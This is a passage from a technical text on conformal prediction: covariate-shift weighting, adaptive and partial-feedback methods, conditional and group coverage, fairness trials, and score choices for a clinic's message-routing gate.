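In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of the answer for any given input does not. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee. Let $w(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, meaning how common an input $x$ is in deployment divided by how common it was in calibration. For a new input $x$, calibration case $i$ and the new case receive the weights

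$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

The cut-off is the lowest calibration score such that the calibration cases scoring at or below it have a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$. If the total weight of all the calibration cases is less than $1-\alpha$, every answer stays in the set. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule.

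Covariate shift changes one step of the proof. Under exchangeability, each of the clinic's 20 messages was equally likely to be the new one, but now that probability is proportional to $w$, so it is higher for kinds of message that have become more common.

Suppose the clinic's four highest scores (0.55, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.91) came from messages that relatives wrote for patients, and the other 15 came from patients themselves. Relative to patients' messages, relatives' messages are now twice as common as they were during calibration. Only the ratios between weights matter, so each relative's message can have a weight of 2 and each patient's message a weight of 1. The share of the total weight at or below each score is then:

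| Score | Ordinary rule | New message from a patient | New message from a relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 17/20 = 85% | 19/24 = 79.2% | 19/25 = 76% |
| 0.72 | 18/20 = 90% | 21/24 = 87.5% | 21/25 = 84% |
| 0.91 | 19/20 = 95% | 23/24 = 95.8% | 23/25 = 92% |

The cut-off moves from 0.72 to 0.91 for both kinds of message, so the set now includes any department with a probability of at least 0.09. Message A still gets {1}. Message B still gets {1, 2}, because department 3 has a probability of only 0.08. Message C, whose set was empty before, now gets all four departments.

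If the shift were larger, with relatives' messages four times as common as before, the 19 calibration cases would hold only 31/35 of the weight, or 88.6%, when a relative wrote. That would be too little to rule out any department, so the prediction set for every such message would include all four.

Uneven weights also make the calibration set count for less. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

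$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}$$

For the clinic, with weights of 2 and 1, this is $23^2/31$, or about 17 cases instead of 19.

In practice the likelihood ratio is rarely known, but users can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. They train a separate classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs, then weight each input by $\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})$, where $\hat{p}$ is the classifier's estimated probability that the input came from deployment. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wings, using a deliberately shifted test set. Over 5,000 random splits and with a 90% target, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The test was favourable because the inputs had only five dimensions and one of the two classifiers used to estimate the weights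 could represent the shift exactly. Estimating the ratio for free text is likely to be much harder, and if the estimate is poor, the guarantee no longer applies.

The theorem also requires that every kind of input that occurs in deployment had some chance of entering the calibration set. A gate that gets labels only for deferred messages violates this condition, because easy messages have no chance of entering the set, and weighting cannot make up for their absence.

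The clinic can meet this condition with random audits, for example by having a person check one in 20 of the messages that the classifier would otherwise route unchecked. As long as the gate's rule stays fixed, the chance that a message gets a label depends only on its content, and the clinic knows that chance exactly. It can therefore give deferred messages a weight of 1 and audited ones a weight of 20. These unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. Out of 1,000 messages, 400 deferred and 30 audited ones are equivalent to only about 81 equally weighted cases. But the audit would probably find the new style of letter, since about five of the 30 audited messages would be misrouted.

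### Fixed weights and a limit on lost coverage

Often nobody knows how the data have changed, only that recent cases are more relevant than old ones. Barber and colleagues' method lets the user choose a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data. The new case has a weight of 1, and the method normalises the weights and computes the cut-off as before:

$$\tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + \dots + w_n + 1}$$

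The resulting guarantee allows for some loss of coverage. Let $Z$ be the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new case and case $i$ swapped, and let $R$ turn a sequence into its list of scores. Then

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) \,-\, \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i \, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R(Z), R(Z^i)\big)$$

The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases doesn't change the distribution of the data, so every distance is 0 and the full guarantee holds for any fixed weights. This result doesn't cover weights that depend on the inputs, such as those used to correct for covariate shift.

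For independent cases, the loss is at most twice the weighted average distance between an old case's distribution and the new one's:

$$\text{loss of coverage} \;\le\; 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i \, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_i, Z_{n+1})$$

A natural choice is to let the weights shrink by a constant factor $\rho$ with each step into the past, so that $w_i = \rho^{\,n+1-i}$. If the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the loss of coverage is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this bound is two percentage points. After a sudden change $k$ steps ago, the loss is at most $\rho^k$, which is 37 points after 100 new cases and 5 points after 300.

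Smaller weights on old cases reduce the possible loss of coverage but leave fewer cases to set the cut-off. If every weight is 0, no coverage is lost, but the set contains every possible answer. On the electricity data, weights with $\rho = 0.99$ raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When Barber and colleagues also gave recent cases more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the original unweighted ones.

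The bound is more useful for choosing weights than for certifying a system, because the user usually can't measure the distances in it. The coverage loss it allows also doesn't shrink with α. A loss of two percentage points matters little when α = 0.10, but it could triple the error rate when α = 0.01.

### Adjusting the error level after each case

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumptions about how the data arise. Their method builds each set with a working error level $\alpha_t$, checks whether the set contained the true answer, and adjusts the level for the next case:

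$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

For any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary picks, the average error over $T$ steps satisfies

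$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

The proof relies on the working level staying between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level's total change after $T$ steps is $\gamma$ times the sum of the differences $\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t$, so that sum is bounded too, and the average difference shrinks towards 0 over many cases. With a starting level of 0.1 and the same step size, the bound on the average difference is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000.

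A long-run average is a weaker guarantee than a probability for the next case. Out of every ten messages, a clinic could return all four departments for the first nine and an empty set for the tenth. Its long-run coverage would be exactly 90% without anyone reading a message, but each set would be certain either to contain the right department or to miss it. Adaptive conformal inference behaves more sensibly than this, but after a sudden change it can still miss many times in a row and later restore the average with very large sets, which doesn't help the patients whose messages were already misrouted.

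The method works well when the true outcome is soon known. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of share prices. They examined 12 stocks and chose to show four on which a fixed error level clearly failed. The fixed level lost coverage for long periods, including for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that independent 10% errors would produce. Gao, Wang and Yu, in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation*, applied the method to forecasts of AI agents' quality scores. Their intervals widened by 35% after new releases and then settled.

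If the step size is too small, the sets adapt slowly, and if it is too large, they swing between too small and too big. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the method as highly sensitive to the step size and lists four later methods that try to fix this.

Every update needs $\mathrm{err}_t$, but a gate leaves some messages unchecked, and the clinic can't compute $\mathrm{err}_t$ for those. If the clinic counted them as hits, each one would raise the working level and shrink the sets. At an error level of 0.2, message B already gets {1} instead of {1, 2}, so the classifier would route it and nobody would check it either. If the clinic skipped those updates instead, the guarantee would cover only the deferred messages.

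### Calibrating with missing labels

Some recent methods do not need a label at every step, though they suit a gate to different degrees. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents a method that keeps long-term coverage when feedback arrives only some of the time. As Skalse and colleagues describe this setting, outside circumstances determine the chance of feedback. This differs from a gate, whose own decisions determine which labels it gets.

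*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies a system that learns the true answer only if the prediction set contains it. A clinic would be in this position if it showed patients a short list of departments and let them choose one or tick "none of these". Yang and colleagues treat each possible cut-off as a slot machine in a bandit problem, where a gambler sees the payout only of the machine he plays. The gambler's regret is how much worse he does than if he had always played the best single machine. They prove that the error rate exceeds α by at most the regret per round plus a term that vanishes over time. Known algorithms drive the regret per round to zero, even against an adversary who reacts to earlier sets. The method also uses the information in a miss, since any smaller set would have missed the true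 answer too. It still requires feedback after every set on whether the set contained the true answer, and a gate doesn't get that feedback for the messages it routes.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) extends the study of partial feedback to systems that can decline to answer. Earlier work on such systems had mostly assumed independent draws.

Skalse and colleagues come closest to the gate's situation. In each round, their system either issues a set or requests the true label, but never both, so it never gets the true label for a case where it issued a set. It requests a label with a small probability $\epsilon$. Each label shows how every possible cut-off would have done on that case. Because the system requests a label only once in $1/\epsilon$ rounds on average, it weights each of these results by $1/\epsilon$, on the same principle that gave the clinic's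 audited messages a weight of 20. In the other rounds, the system picks a cut-off at random, favouring those with the best estimated record of producing small sets that contain the true label.

Over $T$ rounds, with $|M|$ possible cut-offs and labels requested in a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of rounds on average, expected coverage is at least

$$\beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln |M|}+1}{T^{1/3}}$$

where the user chooses β. This measure counts every request for a label as a miss. With six cut-offs and 8,000 messages, the clinic would ask about 5% of the time, and coverage could fall short of β by up to 18 points. With a million messages, it would ask 1% of the time and the shortfall would be at most 3.7 points. So the worst-case guarantee is weak for a small clinic, although coverage in the experiments stayed above it. On the safety prompts, Skalse and colleagues compared their method with adaptive conformal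 inference, which saw the label of every prompt while theirs saw about 5% of them. Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets for the same coverage, but the difference was modest.

A gate's ordinary deferrals can't replace these random requests, because they depend on the size of the set. A clinic using this method would have to ask about some messages at random, including ones that look easy. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing more cleverly when to ask cannot improve the worst-case guarantee. Their result assumes that the whole sequence of messages is fixed in advance, so it does not cover a sender who notices which messages go through unchecked and writes the next one accordingly.

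## Average coverage and coverage for a particular case

Even when its messages are exchangeable, the clinic's 90% is an average over every kind of message, and it can hide large differences between them. Suppose nine messages in ten are typed and easy to route, and their sets contain the right department 95% of the time. The tenth is a handwritten letter, and for letters the sets contain the right department only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is exactly on target:

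$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90$$

Of every 1,000 messages, the sets omit the right department for 45 of the 900 typed ones and 55 of the 100 handwritten letters. Coverage is therefore 90% overall but only 45% for letters, and a patient who writes by hand may wrongly assume that the 90% applies to their letter.

Average coverage also depends on the mix of letters and typed messages. If letters become as common as typed messages, average coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 70%, even though coverage for each kind stays the same. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) deals with shifts like this, where only the shares of known groups change. Weighting each calibration letter nine times as heavily as a typed message, as in the earlier correction for covariate shift, brings the average back to 90%, but letters could still have lower coverage than typed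 messages.

### Coverage within a class, within a group and for one input

Marginal coverage is coverage averaged over all inputs and over draws of the calibration set. Conditional coverage is coverage within some narrower category, and the category can be a class, a group or a single input:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{marginal:} \quad & \mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha \\
\text{within a class:} \quad & \mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X) \mid Y = y\big) \ge 1-\alpha \\
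\text{within a group:} \quad & \mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X) \mid X \in G\big) \ge 1-\alpha \\
\text{for one input:} \quad & \mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha
\end{aligned}$$

For the clinic, a class is all the messages that belong to one department, and a group could be all the handwritten letters. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls coverage within a class "label conditional" and coverage for one input "object conditional". He also considers coverage for one fixed calibration set, which follows a Beta distribution, as described earlier. Coverage among the cases on which a system acts is different from all of these, because the prediction set determines which cases those are.

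Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges with 95% marginal coverage could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is far enough above 95% to make up for it. Patients want coverage that holds for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

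### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Coverage for every single input turns out to be too much to ask. The impossibility theorem rests on four premises:

1. The method assumes nothing about the data except that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, which may be any distribution.
2. The guarantee holds for the finite number of calibration cases at hand.
3. Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ at every possible input.
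4. The input in question, $x_0$, has zero probability of occurring exactly, as is true of any single value of a continuous measurement.

Suppose the clinic's classifier also uses each patient's blood pressure, recorded so finely that no two readings agree. Let $x_0$ be a particular message with a particular reading. Suppose a second clinic is identical except that the right department at $x_0$ is picked at random from the four. The calibration sets of the two clinics have the same distribution, because the chance that either contains $x_0$ is zero. The method is therefore equally likely to output any given prediction set at $x_0$ in both clinics.

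In the second clinic, a set with $m$ departments contains the right one with probability $m/4$. The method has to reach 90% coverage there too, so its sets at $x_0$ must contain at least 3.6 departments on average. They must then be just as large in the first clinic, even if the right department is obvious. With $K$ possible labels,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{C}(x_0)\big| \ge K(1-\alpha)$$

The earlier rule of nine full sets and one empty one does just as well, even though it ignores the messages. The result is worse for numerical answers, where the average width of the interval has to be infinite because the second clinic could draw its answer at $x_0$ from a range of any width.

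Vovk proved a version of the theorem in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved another in 2014. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) traces the result to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. The argument with two clinics follows a 2026 proof by Tibshirani and colleagues. In terms of hypothesis testing, they show that no valid test can reject a random label at $x_0$ more than a fraction α of the time. They derive this from a theorem in a 1955 paper by Kraft, who credited it to Le Cam.

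The theorem limits what a method can guarantee for all distributions. It does not show that coverage is poor at any particular input, and a good model may come close to 90% almost everywhere. The theorem also applies only when all its premises hold. The textbook regression interval drops the first premise by assuming normally distributed errors. Weaker assumptions, such as that similar inputs have similar answers, allow coverage at each input to approach the target as the amount of data grows.

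Dropping the fourth premise helps only if inputs repeat. A text message is not a continuous measurement, so each possible message has some small probability $p_0$ of occurring. The two clinics' calibration sets can then differ only if the message appears among the $n$ calibration cases, which has probability at most $np_0$. The bound becomes $K(1-\alpha-np_0)$. For a one-in-a-million message and 1,000 calibration cases, the bound is 3.596 departments instead of 3.6.

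Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee, coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude solution is to run the ordinary method with error level αδ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the sets miss at most 0.5% of the time. Even if every miss fell on the same tenth of patients, their miss rate would be only 5%. But the doctor must then give 99.5% ranges instead of 95% ones, and these may be far too wide to use. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can achieve an essentially smaller average width, because the guarantee must hold for every subgroup of sufficient size, including one made up of the patients the method serves badly. Useful guarantees therefore have to cover a restricted list of groups.

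### Separate cut-offs and their price

If the clinic cares about handwritten letters, it can calibrate them separately. Letters are exchangeable among themselves, so the argument from ranks still holds when only letters are used. The cut-off for letters rises until their sets reach 90% coverage. The cut-off for typed messages falls, because their coverage was 95% and needs to be only 90%. Vovk and colleagues introduced this approach in 2003 as Mondrian conformal prediction. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the method as dividing all possible pairs of input and label into non-overlapping regions, so it can treat classes and groups in the same way.

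Each cut-off now depends on fewer cases. If 99 of the clinic's 999 calibration messages are letters, coverage for letters varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.95 points for overall coverage with a single cut-off. To get the same precision for letters, the clinic would need 999 of them, which means labelling about 10,000 messages if one in ten is a letter. At α = 0.1, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases has an infinite cut-off, so its sets contain every department.

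Dividing the data by several features makes this worse. Five age bands, five languages and two sexes give 50 groups. Even if 950 calibration messages were spread evenly over them, each group would have only 19, and its coverage would have a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. In practice, some groups would have fewer than nine messages.

A common cut-off can leave a rare class with low coverage. Suppose department 4 receives 5% of the messages. The classifier saw few examples of them in training and tends to give department 4 a low probability even when it is correct. If that probability reaches the 0.28 threshold for only 40% of the department's own messages, its coverage is 40%. Overall coverage is still 90% if 92.6% of the other departments' messages are covered. Department 4 contributes only one calibration score in 20, so its messages have little effect on the common cut-off.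 Even if every one of them got a set without department 4, coverage of 94.7% for the rest would meet the overall target.

*Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) sets out the remedy in terms of p-values. A label-conditional p-value compares a candidate only with calibration cases that have the same label:

$$p^y = \frac{1+\#\{i : Y_i = y,\; S_i \ge s(X_{n+1},y)\}}{1+\#\{i : Y_i = y\}}$$

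This guarantees coverage for each class, but a very rare class can make the prediction sets less useful for the other classes. If the calibration set has only four messages for department 4, that department's p-value can never be lower than 1/5. At α = 0.1, department 4 would then be in the set for every message, so the only possible singleton would be {4}. A gate that acts only on singletons would have to defer every message that clearly belonged to another department.

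A compromise is to group classes with similar score distributions into clusters and give each cluster its own cut-off. Ding and colleagues proposed this method in 2023, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) study it in *Beyond Procedure*. Pooling avoids the unstable cut-offs of rare classes, but the guarantee holds only for each cluster as a whole, so coverage for a rare class may still fall below the guaranteed level.

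### Groups that overlap

Mondrian conformal prediction cannot handle a letter that belongs to several groups at once, such as one that a relative wrote by hand for a patient over 65. The clinic could calibrate all eight combinations of these three features separately, but that would leave too little data for each. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids splitting the data by letting the cut-off vary with the input.

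They start by rewriting coverage at every input as a condition on weighted averages. It is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(X)\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in \mathcal{C}(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\Big] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem rules out sets that achieve this for every $f$, but the user can choose a shorter list. If the only function is the constant 1, the condition is marginal coverage. Adding a function that is 1 for letters and 0 otherwise requires correct coverage for letters as well.

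For the clinic's three groups, the cut-off could take the form

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\mathbf{1}\{\text{handwritten}\} + \beta_2\mathbf{1}\{\text{over 65}\} + \beta_3\mathbf{1}\{\text{from a relative}\}$$

The method chooses the four β values by quantile regression, which minimizes a penalty on the distance between each score and its cut-off. The penalty per unit of distance is $1-\alpha$ for scores above the cut-off and α for scores below it. At α = 0.1, the penalty per unit is nine times as large for scores above, so the best cut-offs leave about one score in ten above them. As in full conformal prediction, the fit includes the new message with the candidate department's score. The department stays in the set if that score is no higher than $g(x)$.

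The effect of slightly increasing $\beta_1$ shows why coverage is right within each group. The increase raises the penalty for every letter below its cut-off and lowers it for every letter above. At the best value of $\beta_1$ these effects cancel, which, ties aside, happens only when a share α of the letters is above the cut-off. When the candidate is the true department, the new message is exchangeable with the others, so if it is a letter, it also has probability α of being above its cut-off. The same reasoning applies to the other groups.

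With $m$ groups, counting the whole population as one, and scores that vary continuously, the guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X) \mid X \in G\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{m}{(n+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X \in G)}$$

For the clinic, $m$ is 4. With 999 calibration messages, a tenth of which are letters, coverage for letters is between 90% and 94%. A randomised version gives exactly 90%. Neither version guarantees coverage for combinations, such as letters from relatives, unless the clinic adds a term for them.

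The same sets also keep their coverage when the mix of groups changes. If letters and typed messages each have 90% coverage, average coverage is 90% whether letters make up a tenth of the messages or half, and the clinic doesn't need to know the new share in advance.

Gibbs and colleagues tested a more flexible version by predicting communities' violent crime rates from population, income, unemployment, age and racial make-up. They calibrated on 650 communities with a 90% target. Over 200 random splits, split conformal prediction reached the target only on average. Their method also reached it when they weighted communities by the percentage of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents. For age and income, they allowed a very large family of functions, for which exact coverage is impossible, and used the method to estimate how far coverage was from the target. The estimates showed too little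 coverage for communities with older residents and too much for those with high median incomes.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) criticizes the method for the computation needed to find a new cut-off for every input. In the paper's experiments, the method also produced sets significantly larger than optimal, which the paper attributes partly to the stronger guarantee. Gibbs and colleagues report that most of the computation is a single fit on the calibration set, after which updates for new cases are quick.

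### Equal coverage and equal outcomes

In 2020, Romano and colleagues proposed equal coverage as a standard of fairness between social groups, such as women and men, and many researchers adopted it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether equal coverage leads to fair results when people use the sets to make decisions.

Six hundred people recruited online took part in pre-registered randomised trials, 200 for each of three tasks. The tasks were to name the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, to infer an occupation from a short biography, and to identify the emotion in a voice recording. Each participant answered 50 questions after some practice. A quarter had no help, and the rest saw prediction sets from one of three methods. Two of these were conformal methods with a 90% coverage target, one with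 a common cut-off and one with a separate cut-off for each group.

To compare benefits, Cresswell and colleagues calculated the factor by which the sets raised the odds of a correct answer in each group, then divided the largest factor by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means all groups gained equally. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the common cut-off and the second is for separate cut-offs.

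| Task | Groups | Largest coverage gap (points) | Largest gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Four age groups | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies | Women, men | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Recordings | Women, men | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Separate cut-offs made coverage more equal but benefits less equal in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. With the same model and score, the only way to raise coverage for a harder group is to add labels to its sets, while the easier group's sets shrink. People gain more from smaller sets, so the group on which the model already did well gains most. In the photograph task, separate cut-offs changed the odds of a correct answer for older people from 8% higher than with no help to 9% lower, although the second figure was not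 significantly different from no effect.

The increase in inequality is consistent across tasks, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker. It is mainly a correlation across nine combinations of task and method, and one combination does not fit the pattern. In the biography task, the third method, which fixes the average set size instead of the coverage, gave women and men sets of almost equal size, with a gap of 0.01, but the ratio of benefits was 1.34, as high as with separate cut-offs. Equalising coverage with separate cut-offs also changed which group gained more in this task, from men under the common cut-off to women.

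Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up study with language models in place of people. Two of its authors had worked on the original study, so it is not an independent check. As with people, separate cut-offs led to less equal benefits in all three tasks, but the size of the effect differed. For recordings, the amount by which the ratio exceeded 1 rose from 1% to 28% with people and from 11% to 79% with a model. For biographies, it rose from 12% to 33% with people but only from 6.9% to 8.1% with a model. Across five conformal methods and four datasets, benefits tended to be more equal when gaps in set size were smaller, but less equal when gaps in coverage were smaller.

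Both studies recommend equalising set sizes instead of coverage, and Liu and colleagues favour cut-offs for clusters of labels over cut-offs for social groups. This advice applies when people see the sets and make the final choice. Equal set sizes can leave the harder group with more sets that miss the correct answer, which may matter more when nobody reviews the answer. A gate can add another inequality, because it defers more cases from a group with larger sets. In 2025, Tasar proposed measuring this inequality as the difference in deferral rates between groups.

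## What the size of the set measures

A gate that defers when the set is large treats size as a measure of uncertainty. That assumption is worth checking because, with the cut-off from the clinic's 19 calibration messages, A got a set of one department and B a set of two, but C, whose four probabilities were almost equal, got an empty set. The classifier and cut-off were the same for all three, so the explanation must lie in the score.

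### Why the smallest sets can be empty

The clinic's score, one minus the probability of the label, comes from *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016). Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth point out in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) that this score gives the smallest sets on average if the model's probabilities are correct. Each label in a set adds one to the size and its own probability to the coverage, so the clinic can reach 90% average coverage with the fewest labels by taking the most probable ones, whichever messages they belong to. Department 2 is correct for 40 of every 100 messages like B, while the most probable department for messages like C is correct for only 27, and the cut-off requires 28.

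If the classifier's probabilities were correct, coverage would be 90% for messages like A, 88% for messages like B and zero for messages like C. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) criticises the simple score for this reason. The score applies the same threshold to inputs where one label has nearly all the probability and to inputs where the labels share it almost equally.

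Their alternative, Adaptive Prediction Sets, adds up probability from the top label down. Without randomisation, the score of a label is the total probability of all labels at least as probable as itself:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{y' :\, \hat{p}(y' \mid x) \,\ge\, \hat{p}(y \mid x)} \hat{p}(y' \mid x)$$

The rest of the procedure is unchanged. The clinic would need a new cut-off, because its calibration messages now have different scores. Suppose that it comes out at 0.95:

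| Message | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 | Department 4 | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 2 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3 |

More ambiguous messages now get larger sets, but a set can still be empty. A message with a probability of 0.99 for department 1 would get an empty set, because 0.99 is above 0.95. An empty set now means that the top label was too probable, whereas with the simple score it means that no label was probable enough.

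The usual version includes a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each input. It counts only a fraction $u$ of the label's own probability:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{y' :\, \hat{p}(y' \mid x) \,>\, \hat{p}(y \mid x)} \hat{p}(y' \mid x) \;+\; u\,\hat{p}(y \mid x)$$

If the classifier's probabilities are correct and calibration data are plentiful, the cut-off for 90% coverage is close to 0.90. Message A then gets {1}. Message B gets departments 1 and 2, plus department 3 a quarter of the time, and C gets three departments, plus the fourth 55% of the time. Coverage is 90% for each kind of message, because including the extra department at these rates adds exactly the probability needed to reach 90%. For the message with 0.99, the method has to lower coverage by returning an empty set about 9% of the time.

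Some empty sets are unavoidable for a very accurate model. With all the scores discussed so far, the top label enters the set first, so a set without it is empty. A classifier that is right 97% of the time can therefore have exactly 90% coverage only if some of its sets are empty. The score determines whether ambiguous or clear inputs get those empty sets.

Romano and colleagues tested the two scores on simulated data with ten labels and known probabilities. Even with the true probabilities, the single threshold left coverage well below 90% in the worst-covered part of the input space. Adaptive Prediction Sets reached the target there, with slightly larger sets.

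### Penalising long sets

The adaptive score works less well with many labels. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 possible labels. With one network and a 90% target, the sets contained 19 labels on average. Most of the labels form a tail of tiny probabilities in largely random order. If 5% of the calibration images have their true label in this tail, a 95% set has to reach far into it for other images too.

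Their regularised variant adds a penalty to labels far down the list. If $r(x,y)$ is the label's rank, the score increases by

$$c \cdot \max\{0,\; r(x,y) - r_0\}$$

where the user chooses the penalty $c$ and the rank $r_0$ after which it applies. With the same network and target, the average size fell from 19 to 2, and coverage was still correct.

The penalty can also remove differences in set size that reflected real differences between inputs. With $r_0 = 2$ and $c = 0.2$, department 3's score for message C rises from 0.78 to 0.98. If the cut-off stayed at 0.95, C would get two departments, the same number as B. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this tension between small sets and sets that adapt to the input. A system that always returned five labels might meet its coverage target, but a reader could learn nothing about a particular image from the size of its set.

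### Optimising for singletons

For a gate that acts only on singletons, the difference between two and three labels doesn't matter, while the difference between one and two decides who handles the case. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, build a score around this. They start from the problem of minimising

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\mathcal{C}(X)| > 1\big) + w\,\mathbb{E}\,|\mathcal{C}(X)|$$

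subject to the coverage target, where $w$ sets how much average size matters. For a given reward $\eta$ per unit of probability covered, the best set for an input minimises

$$\mathbf{1}\{|S| > 1\} + w\,|S| - \eta \sum_{y \in S} \hat{p}(y \mid x)$$

The set grows as $\eta$ increases. A label's score is the lowest reward at which the label enters the set, and ordinary split calibration then determines the cut-off.

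With $w = 0.5$ and a cut-off of 3.5, messages A and B both get {1}, and C gets all four departments. Adding a second department incurs the full penalty for a set that is no longer a singleton, while each further department adds a penalty of only 0.5. For message C, two departments would cover too little probability to justify the penalty, but four would cover all of it. C's set therefore jumps from one department to four as the reward rises.

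At $w = 0$, this happens for every input. The set is the top label if its probability is high enough and the full list of labels otherwise. As $w$ grows without limit, the method turns into the simple probability score. Wang and colleagues used separate tuning data to choose values in between. The table gives the average set size and the share of sets with more than one label at 95% coverage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, answered the exam questions, which had four options each.

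| Score | ImageNet photographs (1,000 labels) | Kidney-cell images (8 labels) | Exam questions (4 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probability | 2.27; 46.6% | 2.65; 78.8% | 2.43; 67.5% |
| Regularised adaptive | 3.16; 60.3% | 2.84; 84.4% | 2.60; 77.9% |
| Singleton-optimized | 2.48; 37.0% | 2.85; 63.8% | 2.48; 58.7% |
| Singleton-optimized, $w = 0$ | 249.5; 24.9% | 4.93; 56.2% | 2.63; 54.4% |

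The network and the coverage were the same in every row for the photographs. But a gate that acted only on sets with one label would have deferred between a quarter and three-fifths of the images, depending on the score. The deferral rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard the images were.

Two scores can also have the same overall coverage but very different coverage at each set size. Wang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet sets into five bands by size. With the simple score, coverage in the worst band missed the 95% target by about 20 percentage points. When they tuned the singleton-optimized score for even coverage instead, the gap fell to about 4 points and the average set size rose to 3.4.

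### Size and information

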